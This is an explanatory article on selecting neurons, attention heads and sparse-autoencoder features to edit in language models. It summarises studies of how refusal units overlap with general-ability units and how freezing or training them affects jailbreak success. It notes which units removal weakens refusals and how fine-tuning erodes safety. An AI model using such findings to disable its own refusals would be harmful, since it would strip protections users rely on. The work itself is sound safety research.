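# Choosing which units of a neural network to edit so that its general abilities survive

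## What does it mean to edit chosen units of a neural network?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text before it. Training adjusts billions of numerical weights, and no engineer decides in advance which of them will handle grammar, arithmetic or the refusal of dangerous requests. Developers who later want to change one behaviour can retrain the whole network, or they can search for the few components that matter most to that behaviour and change only those, leaving nearly all the weights as they were. But a component that helps a model refuse a request for a bomb recipe may also help it write ordinary sentences.

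A *unit* here is any component that a researcher can edit on its own: a neuron, an attention head or channel, an expert, or a sparse autoencoder feature.

### Neurons, heads, experts and features

Almost all current language models are transformers. For each token, a transformer carries a vector (a long list of numbers) through a stack of layers. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes this vector, called the residual stream, as the sum of the outputs of all previous layers. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part, which many papers call the MLP. Each part takes the stream as input and adds its output to it.

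A feed-forward block expands the incoming vector into a wider hidden layer, and each coordinate of that hidden layer is a *neuron*. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) compared the block to a memory in which every neuron pairs a key, the pattern it matches, with a value, the vector it outputs. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, wrote the block's output as a sum over neurons:

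FFN(x) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ, where mᵢ = f(x · kᵢ)

Here x is the incoming vector, kᵢ holds the input weights of neuron i, and f is a simple nonlinear function. The neuron's activation, mᵢ, changes from token to token, while its output vector, vᵢ, stays the same for any text. The 12-layer version of GPT-2 has 3,072 neurons per layer, or 36,864 in all. Because the block's output is a sum, deleting neuron i subtracts exactly mᵢvᵢ from it at that token. Later layers then receive a slightly different stream, so their outputs can change too.

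Newer models such as Llama-3 and Qwen3 use a gated design, SwiGLU, which *Prox* (2026) describes as the most widely adopted of its kind. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) explains that each neuron in this design has two sets of input weights, and its activation is the product of two values computed from the stream, one of which acts as a gate. That product still multiplies one fixed output vector, so the sum above still holds. Neurons with the older ReLU function, which turns negative inputs into zero, often have an activation of exactly zero, but gated neurons almost never do. Anyone who wants to count how often a gated neuron is active must therefore first choose a threshold.

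An *attention head* moves information between token positions. It assigns weights to the earlier tokens, gathers information from those with high weight, and adds the resulting vector to the stream. *From Detection to Refusal* (Chu, Sun and Weng, 2026) compares heads with neurons using two prompts that ask how to make a "bomb" and how to make a "model" from everyday items. A head can attend to the one word that differs, whereas a neuron operates at a single token position and can only transform what heads and earlier layers have already brought there.

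Some models replace the single feed-forward block with many parallel ones, called *experts*. In this mixture-of-experts design, a small component called the router scores every expert for each token, and the model runs only the few with the highest scores (*When Are Experts Misrouted?*, 2026). An expert is a much coarser unit than a neuron, since switching one off disables a whole feed-forward block. Some models also have general-purpose experts that run on every token and are meant to capture common knowledge, according to *MASCing* (2026).

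A *sparse autoencoder feature* is not part of the model at all. Researchers train a second, smaller network, the autoencoder, to rebuild the model's internal vectors from a large dictionary of directions while using only a few at a time. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, use this form:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …, where fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

Each dᵢ is a direction in the dictionary, fᵢ(x) measures how strongly that feature is present, and eᵢ, cᵢ and b are learned parameters. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the activations, which keeps most features at zero. Anthropic built dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet, a model whose size it does not publish. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance. Up to 35% of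 the variance therefore lay outside the dictionary and could not be changed by editing features.

Researchers disagree about whether features are better targets than neurons. Templeton and colleagues compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons and found the features much easier to interpret. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, found only a small gap on a standard set of tests. When simple classifiers tried to recognise concepts from a few units, features scored 0.846 and neurons 0.827 in Gemma-2-2B, and 0.879 and 0.876 in Llama-3.1-8B. But transformers with random weights scored 0.798 and 0.837 on the same test, so the test only weakly separates good units from bad ones.

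### Ways of changing a unit

The crudest edit, *zeroing* or ablation, sets a unit's activation to zero on every token. A common variant replaces the activation with its average over a dataset. *Scaling* multiplies the activation, or equivalently the output vector, by a constant. A constant above one strengthens the unit, and zero deletes it. Geva and colleagues almost halved the toxicity of GPT-2's text by raising the weight of only ten neurons.

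*Clamping* holds a unit's activation at a fixed value while the model runs. Clamping to a high value adds the unit's output at every token, whereas scaling has no effect on tokens where the unit is inactive. Templeton and colleagues clamped a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its highest natural activation, and Claude 3 Sonnet began to identify itself as the bridge. *Training only the chosen units* means freezing all other weights and training the model as usual. This can change what a unit responds to and what it adds to the stream, which none of the simpler edits can do.

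Zeroing a unit is often not a neutral way to remove it. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place zeroing, mean replacement and clamping on one scale for units that separate true statements from false ones. A unit's normal value is +1, the midpoint between its values for the two kinds of statement is 0, and its value for the opposite kind is −1. Take an invented neuron with activation 4 on true statements and 3 on false ones. For a true statement, zeroing this neuron puts it at −7 on the scale. This pushes the model well past "false", to a value the neuron never takes in normal use, rather than erasing the distinction between true and false.

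Other units can also compensate for an edit. Ahmad and colleagues studied the instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B (v0.3), Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the true-or-false verdict. As the researchers weakened those neurons step by step, 68 of 81 later components changed their contribution roughly linearly, and 52 of those 68 changed in a direction that offset the loss. Earlier work had treated such compensation as self-repair, but Ahmad and colleagues argue that these components already counteract the neurons before the edit and do so less as the neurons weaken. Under either explanation, the drop in performance after zeroing a unit can understate how much it was contributing. How common this is across a whole network remains open, since the 81 components came from a search for units tied to words of truth and falsity.

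### Why one unit can do two jobs

Choosing which units to edit is difficult because some units respond to several unrelated things. Gurnee and colleagues, who studied seven Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, show one neuron that responds to French text and another that responds to six unrelated short phrases. They call the first neuron *monosemantic*, because it activates for a single property of the input, and the second *polysemantic*. The introductory site AISafety.info describes an image-recognition neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Researchers tested whether it was detecting something that cats and cars share, such as sleekness, but it did not activate for other sleek things.

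The usual explanation is *superposition*: the network represents more properties of its input than it has dimensions to hold them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the smallest case, in which a single number stores two properties. The number is positive when the first is present and negative when the second is. Reading them back fails only when both are present, because they cancel. If each occurs independently on 1% of inputs, this happens about once in 10,000 inputs, so the number can store twice as many properties with few errors. Errors stay infrequent only if the properties are rare. In the small networks of *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), neurons shifted from monosemantic to polysemantic as the properties became rarer. Shi and colleagues also describe a trained toy network in which 50 neurons handle 100 properties, with five to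 seven neurons per property and ten to twelve properties per neuron. Zeroing one of these neurons would disturb at least ten properties without completely removing any of them.

Lecomte and colleagues, in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, show that neurons can also become polysemantic by chance, even when there are enough of them for every property. The random weights at the start of training may tie two unrelated properties to the same neuron, and training then strengthens the overlap. For example, 100 properties form 4,950 pairs. With 1,000 neurons, each pair has a one-in-a-thousand chance of starting out closest to the same neuron, so about five pairs should do so. A third possibility is that the network stores its properties cleanly, but along directions that run diagonally across the neurons.

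Shi and colleagues note that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes to polysemanticity in a trained language model. Some apparent polysemanticity may come from neurons that respond to a word's spelling rather than its meanings. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) examined nine transformers of 110 million to 70 billion parameters and found that one word used in two senses, such as "bank", activated more of the same neurons than a pair of synonyms did. A neuron that responds to the spelling "bank" can appear to represent two properties when it detects only one. The causes matter to an editor mainly because they have different remedies. A change of coordinates can separate properties whose directions don't line up with single neurons, but it can't fully separate more properties than there are dimensions, which is why sparse autoencoders use dictionaries larger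 than the space they describe.

Editing a neuron to change one behavior can also change another. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on threats, 2 on the word "if", and 0 elsewhere. For each unit of activation, its output vector adds 0.9 to the model's raw score for opening with a refusal and 0.5 to its score for a later "then". A researcher who studies refusal sets the neuron's activation to 0. On a threatening prompt, the refusal score falls by 2.7, which makes a refusal about 15 times less likely relative to words that the neuron does not affect. After an "if", the score for "then" falls by 1.0, which makes that word about 2.7 times less likely by the same measure. The researcher wanted only the first change and would miss the second if they tested only on threats.

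A neuron can be polysemantic without being widely used. For example, deleting a neuron that responded to threats and to Portuguese recipes would hardly affect how the network handles everyday text. Conversely, a neuron that responds only to commas matters in nearly all text. So this reference uses two further terms. A *general-purpose unit* is active or important on most ordinary text, whatever the subject. A *shared unit* matters both to the behaviour being edited and to general ability.

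### Choosing units and judging the result

Before editing units, a researcher has to choose which ones to edit. The researcher collects a *target set* of examples that show the behaviour to be changed, such as harmful requests, and a *reference set* of ordinary use that the edit should not affect. The researcher then ranks the units by how strongly they relate to the target set and checks them against the reference set to see what else they do. The *selection budget* is the number of units the researcher may edit.

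There are about 2 × 10²⁸ ways to pick ten neurons from a single layer of GPT-2, and Gurnee and colleagues point out that finding the most predictive subset is computationally hard. As a shortcut, researchers typically score each neuron separately, for example by the difference between its average activation on two classes of text. A high score shows only that the neuron's activation correlates with a behaviour, so testing whether the behaviour depends on the neuron requires an edit.

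The simplest quantity to measure on the reference side is *activation frequency*, the share of tokens or prompts on which a unit is active above a stated threshold. The same unit can look negligible when measured over tokens but general when measured over prompts. For example, if one token in 400 is "if", the invented neuron is active on 0.25% of tokens, but about 92% of thousand-token documents contain at least one of those tokens if they fall at random. Frequency can also show that a label is misleading. Ait Hou and Hwa describe a feature of GPT-2 that an automatic labeller had tied to "intensifying adjectives and adverbs", although it was active on 47.5% of all their inputs.

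Two words describe a good or bad outcome. *Specificity* is how far an edit changes the target behaviour and nothing else, and *capability loss* is the drop in general performance that the edit causes. Ait Hou and Hwa put a number on specificity by replacing the activations of 142 GPT-2 neurons with their averages. When they chose neurons tied to one sense of a word, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by 2.62 on sentences with that sense and by 0.10 on sentences with the other, a difference of 2.52. Neurons that ignored the sense gave a difference of 0.24. A difference alone can flatter an edit, however, since rises of 12 and 9 would score better than rises of 2.62 and 0.10. Capability loss needs its own measurement, and later sections rely on these:

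| Measure | What it captures | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | How poorly the model predicts real text; a value of 10 matches the uncertainty of a choice among ten equally likely tokens | A rise on ordinary text |
| Benchmark accuracy | The share of correct answers on a standard test of knowledge, reasoning or coding | A fall |
| KL divergence | The sum of p · log(p/q) over all possible next tokens, with p the probability before the edit and q the probability after | A rise on the reference set |
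| Over-refusal | The share of harmless requests that the model refuses | A rise |
| Attack success rate | The share of harmful requests, often in a disguised form, that draw a harmful answer | A rise, if the edit was meant to make the model safer |

Each of these measures can miss damage that another detects. Chu and colleagues scaled up heads and neurons tied to refusal in LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, Mistral-7B-Instruct, Guanaco-7B, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct. They then attacked the models with harmful requests that ended in computer-optimised suffixes. The average share of answers that an automatic classifier judged safe rose from 43.2% to 69.7%, while accuracy on four benchmarks dropped by 1.7% on average. Neither figure measures over-refusal, the side effect one would most expect from strengthening units tied to refusal.

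## How far do safety and general ability share the same units?

A model that refuses a request for help with fraud has to parse the sentence, recognise that fraud is illegal and write a grammatical reply. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) use a similar request to explain why safety is hard to separate from general ability in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*. Researchers have measured the overlap between the units used for each in several ways.

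### Weights that score high on both

Wei and colleagues studied Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-2-13B-chat, two models with extensive safety training. Their target set held 420 harmful instructions from a collection named AdvBench, together with the refusals that the 7B model wrote. Their reference set came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions and answers, minus anything related to safety. On each set they scored every weight W separately:

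score(W) = average of |W · ∂L/∂W|

L is the loss, which is high when the model gives the recorded answer a low probability. The derivative is how fast the loss changes as the weight changes, so the product estimates how much the loss would change if the weight became zero. Wei and colleagues call the scored items neurons, but Li and Kim (2024) point out in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis* that they are single weights, and one neuron of Llama-2-7B has about 12,000 weights.

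To measure the overlap in the 7B model, Wei and colleagues took the top 5% of weights on each set and computed the Jaccard index, which is the number of weights on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two random lists of that size would have an index of about 0.026. The index spiked in certain layers and was lower in feed-forward layers than in attention layers. They then compared directions instead of weights. For each weight matrix, they found the 100 directions that carried most of its output on each set and measured how much the two groups overlapped. Safety and general ability again overlapped less in the feed-forward layers.

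A deletion test confirmed that safety and general ability share important weights. When Wei and colleagues deleted the weights with the highest safety scores, the 7B model's average accuracy on six ordinary tests fell from 0.58 to about 0.35. After they excluded the weights that also scored high on the reference set, only about 3% of the weights were specific to safety. Freezing these weights did not reliably preserve refusals during further training.

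### The same neurons with different activations

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for neurons in the sense used here, inside the feed-forward blocks of Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. They compared each model before and after safety training. The training data were pairs of answers in which people had marked one as less harmful, and the method, direct preference optimisation, makes the preferred answers more likely. Each neuron received a change score:

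change score = √(average over tokens of (activation before − activation after)²)

The training adjusted only one multiplier per neuron and did not change the neuron's input or output weights. Each neuron therefore kept the same role in both versions of the model, and only the strength of its activation could differ.

Chen and colleagues treated the 20,000 neurons with the highest change scores as safety neurons. These make up 5.7% of the neurons in Llama-2-7B, 4.4% in Mistral-7B and 2.9% in Gemma-7B. Copying their activations from the safety-trained model into the earlier one recovered more than 90% of the safety performance, while copying the same number of random neurons had no effect. The final version of the paper, *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (NeurIPS 2025), reports the same result for about 5% of neurons. The output vectors of the top safety neurons in Llama-2-7B promoted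 words for food, conjunctions and closing brackets, and none of the listed words concerned safety. This fits the idea that the neurons are also used for text unrelated to safety, though it doesn't show how often they are active.

The researchers then ran the same procedure on seven other preference datasets, two each for safety, helpfulness and reasoning, and one for extracting information from text. In Llama-2-7B, the rankings for safety and helpfulness correlated strongly with each other and much less with the rest. About 15,000 neurons appeared on both the safety and helpfulness lists, which is a 75% overlap if each list held 20,000. Chance would produce only 600 to 1,100 shared neurons, depending on the model. Repeating the safety training with a different random seed gave lists that overlapped by more than 95%, so safety and helpfulness training do not select quite the same neurons.

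Chen and colleagues next swapped the activations of the shared neurons between the two trained versions of each model. In Llama-2-7B, giving the safety-trained version the helpful version's activations raised its helpfulness by 9.3 points and its harm score by 9.7. Giving the helpful version the safety-trained version's activations lowered its harm score by 12.9 points and its helpfulness by 3.5. The scores for Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B changed in the same directions, and the second swap lowered their helpfulness by 1.1 and 2.9 points. Separate rating models produced the two scores, so a point of harm is not equivalent to a point of helpfulness.

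Chen and colleagues propose this as an explanation of the *alignment tax*, the loss of usefulness that can accompany safety training. They argue that safety and helpfulness rely on many of the same neurons but need different activations from them, so training for one shifts those activations away from what the other needs. The swaps support this well, because changing only the shared neurons moved both scores. But helpfulness here means how highly a rating model scores an answer, and the reasoning neurons were largely different ones. The experiment therefore better explains a conflict over how to answer than a loss of skill. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, cautions that studies of the alignment tax measure different things, and recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that a loss is unavoidable.

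The change score also misses shared neurons whose activation stays the same after safety training. For example, the model might need a neuron for grammar in every refusal and in everything else it writes, but if safety training doesn't change the neuron's activation, its score is zero and it appears on neither list.

### Sorting every unit into four groups

Li and Kim sorted all the units of a model instead of comparing two short lists. Their hypothesis is that safety training mainly teaches a model to choose between fulfilling and refusing a request, since a model that can carry out a harmful request already has the knowledge it needs. A choice between two options should need few dedicated units. They proposed four groups:

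- *safety-critical* units, which matter only to safety
- *utility-critical* units, which matter only to general ability
- *complex* units, which contribute to both
- *redundant* units, which contribute to neither

They used the same kinds of data as Wei and colleagues, but scored whole neurons and attention channels:

score of a unit = variance of its activation × squared length of its output weights

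A unit scores high if its activation varies a lot across the examples and its output weights are large. Li and Kim gave every unit a safety score S and a utility score U, adjusted so that layers were comparable. They labeled the units with the lowest S + U redundant. Among the rest, they labeled those with the highest S − U safety-critical and those with the lowest utility-critical. They chose the size of each group by deleting groups of different sizes and testing the model. The safety-critical group, for example, is the largest set whose removal harms safety while general ability stays about the same. They labeled all remaining units complex.

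| Model | Safety-critical | Utility-critical | Redundant | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 1.3% | 13.3% | 14.8% | 70.6% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1.4% | 6.8% | 6.6% | 85.2% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 2.0% | 1.3% | 13.4% | 83.3% |

The complex shares for Llama-3 and Mistral are what remains after subtracting the other three groups. They probably overstate how many units are truly shared, because any unit that fits none of the other groups counts as complex. A unit with scores of 2.0 and 2.1 is clearly important on both sets, but a unit with 0.1 and 0.0, nearly average on both, lands in the same group unless its sum is low enough to count as redundant. Li and Kim ran deletion tests on the other three groups but not on the complex one. Deleting the safety-critical group lowered average accuracy by 1.3 points in Llama-2, 3.6 in Llama-3 and 2.9 in Mistral, so that group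 did not affect safety alone.

In Llama-2-7B-Chat, 96.3% of attention units were complex, compared with 70.5% of feed-forward units. This agrees with the earlier result of Wei and colleagues, but the two kinds of unit differ greatly in size. The attention percentages correspond exactly to 4 safety-critical, 34 utility-critical and 986 complex units out of 1,024, the number of attention heads in the model. A whole head does much more than a single neuron, so it is more likely to serve both purposes. This difference in size can't explain the result of Wei and colleagues, who counted single weights in both kinds of layer.

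The groups also change with training. Li and Kim trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on Dolly, another collection of ordinary instructions, and sorted its units again. About two-thirds of the safety-critical units had become complex, and the complex group had grown from 70.6% to 78.6%. They attribute the alignment tax to a similar shift, in which units that had served only general ability came to serve safety as well when the original Llama-2-7B became a chat model. But they had sorted the original model's units only into useful and redundant, because it had no safety training yet, so a unit could move from useful to complex without contributing any less to general ability.

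### What freezing the units achieved

If further training weakens safety by repurposing safety units, freezing those units should preserve it. Li and Kim froze all safety-critical units, along with either the top 6% or all of the complex units, and then trained the models on ordinary instructions. They tested the models on HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests, and used the classifier Llama Guard to judge the answers. The table shows the share of requests that received a harmful answer.

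| Model and training data | Before training | Nothing frozen | Safety-critical and 6% complex frozen | Safety-critical and all complex frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Alpaca | 2.4% | 18.4% | 12.1% | 7.9% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Dolly | 2.4% | 25.0% | 15.0% | 13.9% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Dolly | 5.8% | 60.0% | 51.8% | 42.1% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, Alpaca | 45.5% | 80.0% | 70.0% | 67.8% |

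Freezing improved safety in every case but never restored it to its original level. With the smaller frozen set, Llama-3 still gave harmful answers to more than half of the requests. Freezing had little effect on general ability. After training on Alpaca, Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 47.9% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with frozen units and 46.8% without. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, it scored 19.6% with frozen units and 19.8% without. However, the frozen versions needed twice as many passes through the training data.

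Safety in Llama-2 was better preserved as Li and Kim froze more of the complex units, though the benefit levelled off at around 9% of them. This suggests that refusals depend on these shared units as well as on the small safety-critical group. Alternatively, freezing any large part of a network may slow its drift. However, Li and Kim show that LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, preserved safety less well than ordinary training. Freezing an equal number of random units would be a closer test, because LoRA can still change what every layer computes.

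Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, found that safety neurons make up less than 1% of the total, and froze only those that were not also important on Wikipedia text. This could not remove all harmful answers, which they attributed to "an insufficient number of non-overlapping safety neurons" (quoted by Li and Kim). Li and Kim also tried the method on Llama-2-7B-Chat, freezing 0.4% of the neurons during training on Alpaca. Harmful answers on HEx-PHI reached 13.3%, only slightly more than the 12.1% they got by freezing about eighteen times as many units. On AdvBench, however, harmful answers reached 4.2% with the smaller set frozen, compared with 2.7% when nothing was frozen.

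Li and Kim conclude that the basic unit of safety in a language model is the neuron. Their results support a narrower claim, because they put most units in the complex group. *EvalSafetyGap* likewise accepts that some refusal behaviour is modular in particular models, but warns that finding its components does not show that safety as a whole is a separate filter.

### More than 90% overlap in seven languages

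The highest figure comes from *Who Transfers Safety?* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), which studied Qwen3-8B and the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. Its "shared safety neurons" are neurons that serve safety in both English and another language, not ones that serve both safety and general ability. Each neuron is one row of an attention layer's query, key or value matrix, or one column of its output matrix.

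Zhang and colleagues scored each neuron by switching it off and measuring how far the model's output vector moved, on average, over a set of prompts. They did this with 802 jailbreak prompts, which try to get around a model's safety training, and with 1,000 harmless prompts, then listed the top-scoring 3% of neurons in each layer for each set. Between 90.8% and 95.1% of the neurons on the harmless list were also on the jailbreak list. Averaged over the three models, this overlap was highest for English (94.7%) and lowest for Bengali (91.0%).

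Zhang and colleagues conclude that the neurons important on harmless prompts are almost a subset of those important on jailbreak prompts. But if both lists contain 3% of the neurons, the reverse is equally true. Removing the overlap leaves roughly 0.15% to 0.28% of attention neurons as specific to safety. Switching these off weakened refusals far more than switching off the same number at random.

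The researchers then trained only the English safety neurons, using harmful prompts and refusals in several languages. In Llama-3.1-8B, attack success on MultiJail, a multilingual set of harmful prompts, fell from 31.5% to 2.2%. Training the same number of random neurons lowered it to 13.1%. General ability held up well. MMLU accuracy, averaged over five languages, went from 79.0% to 79.4% in Gemma-2-9B and from 85.0% to 84.1% in Qwen3-8B.

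This success may not have come from sparing general-purpose neurons. Zhang and colleagues report training 0.51% of the parameters of Llama-3.1-8B. Attention weights make up about a sixth of that model, so the top 3% of attention neurons would account for about 0.5% of its parameters, and the safety-specific neurons among them for less than 0.03%. The reported figure is close to the first of these, so the trained set may have included the neurons that harmless prompts also use.

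### Why the figures cannot be compared directly

| Study | Units | What earns a high score | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Single weights | A large estimated effect on the loss | Lower in feed-forward than in attention layers |
| Chen and colleagues | Feed-forward neurons | A large change of activation during training | About 15,000 neurons on both lists |
| Li and Kim | Neurons and attention channels | Varying activation and large output weights | 71% to 85% of all units |
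| Zhang and colleagues | Rows and columns of attention matrices | A large shift in the output when switched off | 91% to 95% of the top 3% |

The percentages are shares of different totals. Zhang and colleagues' 95% is a share of a short list, so it amounts to less than 3% of attention neurons. Li and Kim report far more sharing, because their 71% is a share of all units in the model. A Jaccard index is not directly comparable with either percentage, since two lists of equal length that share 90% of their members have an index of only 0.82.

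The overlap depends on the threshold used to select neurons, even when the model and the scores stay the same. Suppose that neurons' safety and general scores follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.9. The top halves of the two rankings then have 86% of their neurons in common, but the top 5% have only about 64%. If the scores were unrelated, the expected overlap would equal the share selected, or 50% and 5% in these two cases.

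The choice of score determines which kinds of unit can appear on a list. A neuron that responds to commas would probably rank high on both sets if the score measures its effect on the output, but would rank low on both if the score measures change during safety training, which is unlikely to change how the model handles commas. A neuron whose activation is 5 on every token has zero variance, so Li and Kim's method would classify it as redundant, even though deleting it would remove a large vector from the residual stream at every position.

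The data matter just as much. Harmful requests paired with refusals differ from everyday instructions in subject, length and tone, and refusals repeat a few stock phrases. A neuron that responds to words about crime, or to "I'm sorry", can therefore look specific to safety even if it plays no part in whether the model refuses. The reference set also affects the result, because a neuron that helps a model follow instructions may look unimportant on Wikipedia text but essential on Alpaca.

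An overlap figure is easier to interpret next to a baseline from the same model and score, such as the overlap between coding prompts and cooking prompts. If coding and cooking prompts also shared 92% of their neurons, we would learn nothing particular about safety from a 92% overlap between harmful and harmless prompts. Chen and colleagues' reasoning and information-extraction data come close to such a baseline, so their finding about helpfulness is more informative than the count of 15,000 neurons alone. Comparisons within a study are also more reliable than the percentages themselves. Wei and colleagues used different scores and units from Li and Kim, but both studies found more sharing in attention layers than in feed-forward layers.

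## How does a selection score penalise general use?

Safety and general ability share many units, so ranking units only by their importance to the target behaviour will place some shared units near the top. Researchers avoid this by also scoring each unit's general use. Let T be a unit's score on the target set, such as its average activation on harmful requests, and let f be its activation frequency on the reference set. A unit is a better candidate for editing when T is high and f is low.

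Four invented units show how the rules for combining T and f differ. The selection budget is two.

| Unit | T (target score) | f (frequency on ordinary text) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| D | 0.70 | 0.30 |

Without a penalty, the researcher edits A and D, whose target scores total 1.60. Their frequencies total 1.10, so on average 1.1 of the edited units are active on each token of ordinary text.

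### Excluding units outright

A *set difference* takes the units that rank highest on the target set and removes any that also rank highest on the reference set:

units to edit = (top q% on the target set) minus (top p% on the reference set)

Wei and colleagues isolated their safety-specific weights in this way. In *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models*, Shi, Shen and colleagues (2026) applied the rule to three models that read both images and text: Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B. They used p = q = 3% in every layer.

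The two percentages, q and p, need not be equal. *NeuroBreak* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a visual tool for studying how disguised harmful requests get past a model's safety training. It treats each row of a weight matrix as a neuron and scores it by summing |W · ∂L/∂W| over the row's weights. Raising q admits more candidate safety neurons, while raising p removes more of them for being important on Alpaca. Both start at 1%, and users can change either. For a fine-tuning test on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the researchers set q to 0.5% and p to 1%. Training then changed only 0.2% of the parameters, which suggests that the filter had removed more than half of the candidates.

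Of the four invented units, A and D are the top two by both T and f, so the set difference is empty. If the target list grows to three units (A, D and B) and the reference list shrinks to one (A), the researcher edits D and B. With three target units and two reference units, only B remains. A set difference can therefore leave the researcher with fewer units than the budget allows.

It also ignores how far apart a unit's two scores are. Suppose each list holds the top 100 units. A unit ranked 100th on the target set and 101st on the reference set passes, although it may be almost equally important to both. A unit ranked first on the target set and 100th on the reference set fails, even if its target score is ten times its reference score.

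A simpler method, the *exclusion filter*, drops every unit whose frequency f exceeds a cut-off and ranks the rest by T. A cut-off of 0.10 removes A and D and leaves B and C. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra, 2026) excludes any neuron in the top 0.1% of activations on at least 80% of varied prompts. *RACE* (2026) also filters out general-purpose neurons, using reference text.

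A cut-off puts a clear limit on how often each edited unit is active, but it can treat nearly identical units differently. A unit with f = 0.101 fails a 0.10 cut-off however important it is to the target, while one with f = 0.099 passes without any penalty. Moving the cut-off can also abruptly change which units are selected. At 0.50 the researcher would edit D and B, and at 0.03 only C would remain.

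### Subtracting a penalty

A subtractive score lowers a unit's rank gradually:

score = T − λf

The constant λ (lambda) sets how much target score the researcher will give up to avoid a given amount of general use. With λ = 0.5, the scores of A, B, C and D are 0.50, 0.575, 0.395 and 0.55, so the researcher edits B and D. With λ = 2, they are −0.70, 0.50, 0.38 and 0.10, so the researcher edits B and C. The researcher edits A and D when λ is below 0.4, B and D when it is between 0.4 and about 1.03, and B and C when it is higher. These thresholds depend on the scale of T. If the researcher multiplied every target score by ten, λ would also have to be ten times as large to give the same ranking, so a good value from one study can't simply be carried over to another.

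This formula, with an adjustable λ on frequency, formalises a family of scores so that they are easier to compare. Published scores come close to it in several ways.

Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *CRISP*, subtract one frequency count from another. They train Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B to suppress sparse autoencoder features tied to hazardous knowledge, and they rank features by

number of target tokens on which the feature is active − number of reference tokens on which it is active

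Because these are raw counts, the penalty depends on the relative sizes of the two corpora. If the target corpus has N tokens and the reference corpus has M, the difference equals N × (target frequency − (M/N) × reference frequency). The ratio M/N therefore acts as λ, and doubling the reference corpus doubles the penalty. For biology, Ashuach and colleagues used 5,000 texts per corpus, each cut to 1,000 characters, so λ was close to one.

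*Look Before You Steer* (2026) subtracts a feature's frequency on neutral prompts from its frequency on task prompts, which sets λ to one. It keeps the 300 features with the largest difference, clamps each one, and discards those that barely change the model's output.

Other scores subtract activation strengths instead of frequencies. *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) uses a rule from SAeUron, an earlier method for removing concepts from image generators. The rule divides each feature's average activation by the total for all features on the same data, then subtracts the reference share from the target share. Suppose a feature averages 10 on the target data and 8 on the reference data, while the totals are 1,000 and 800. The raw difference is 2, but only because the target data activates features more strongly overall. The feature's share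 is 1% on both sides, so its score is zero.

How much λ matters can depend on the budget. Shivam, Adjeroh and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Feature Steering for Adjacency-Preserving Identity Unlearning*, edit features of the text encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.4, an image generator, so that it no longer draws a particular person. Their score is

score = (average activation on target prompts − λ × average activation on other prompts) / (spread of activation on both + ε)

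Here the spread is the standard deviation, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The table shows some of the results from varying λ and the number of edited features for one target, Elon Musk. Each value is the erasure of the target minus the damage to images of related people and generic scenes, so higher is better.

| λ | 10 features | 20 features | 30 features | 48 features | 100 features | 200 features |
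|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.375 | 0.327 | 0.328 |
| 0.4 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.375 | 0.326 | 0.317 |
| 0.8 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.350 | 0.342 | 0.313 |
| 1.0 | 0.003 | 0.360 | 0.366 | 0.331 | 0.305 | 0.293 |

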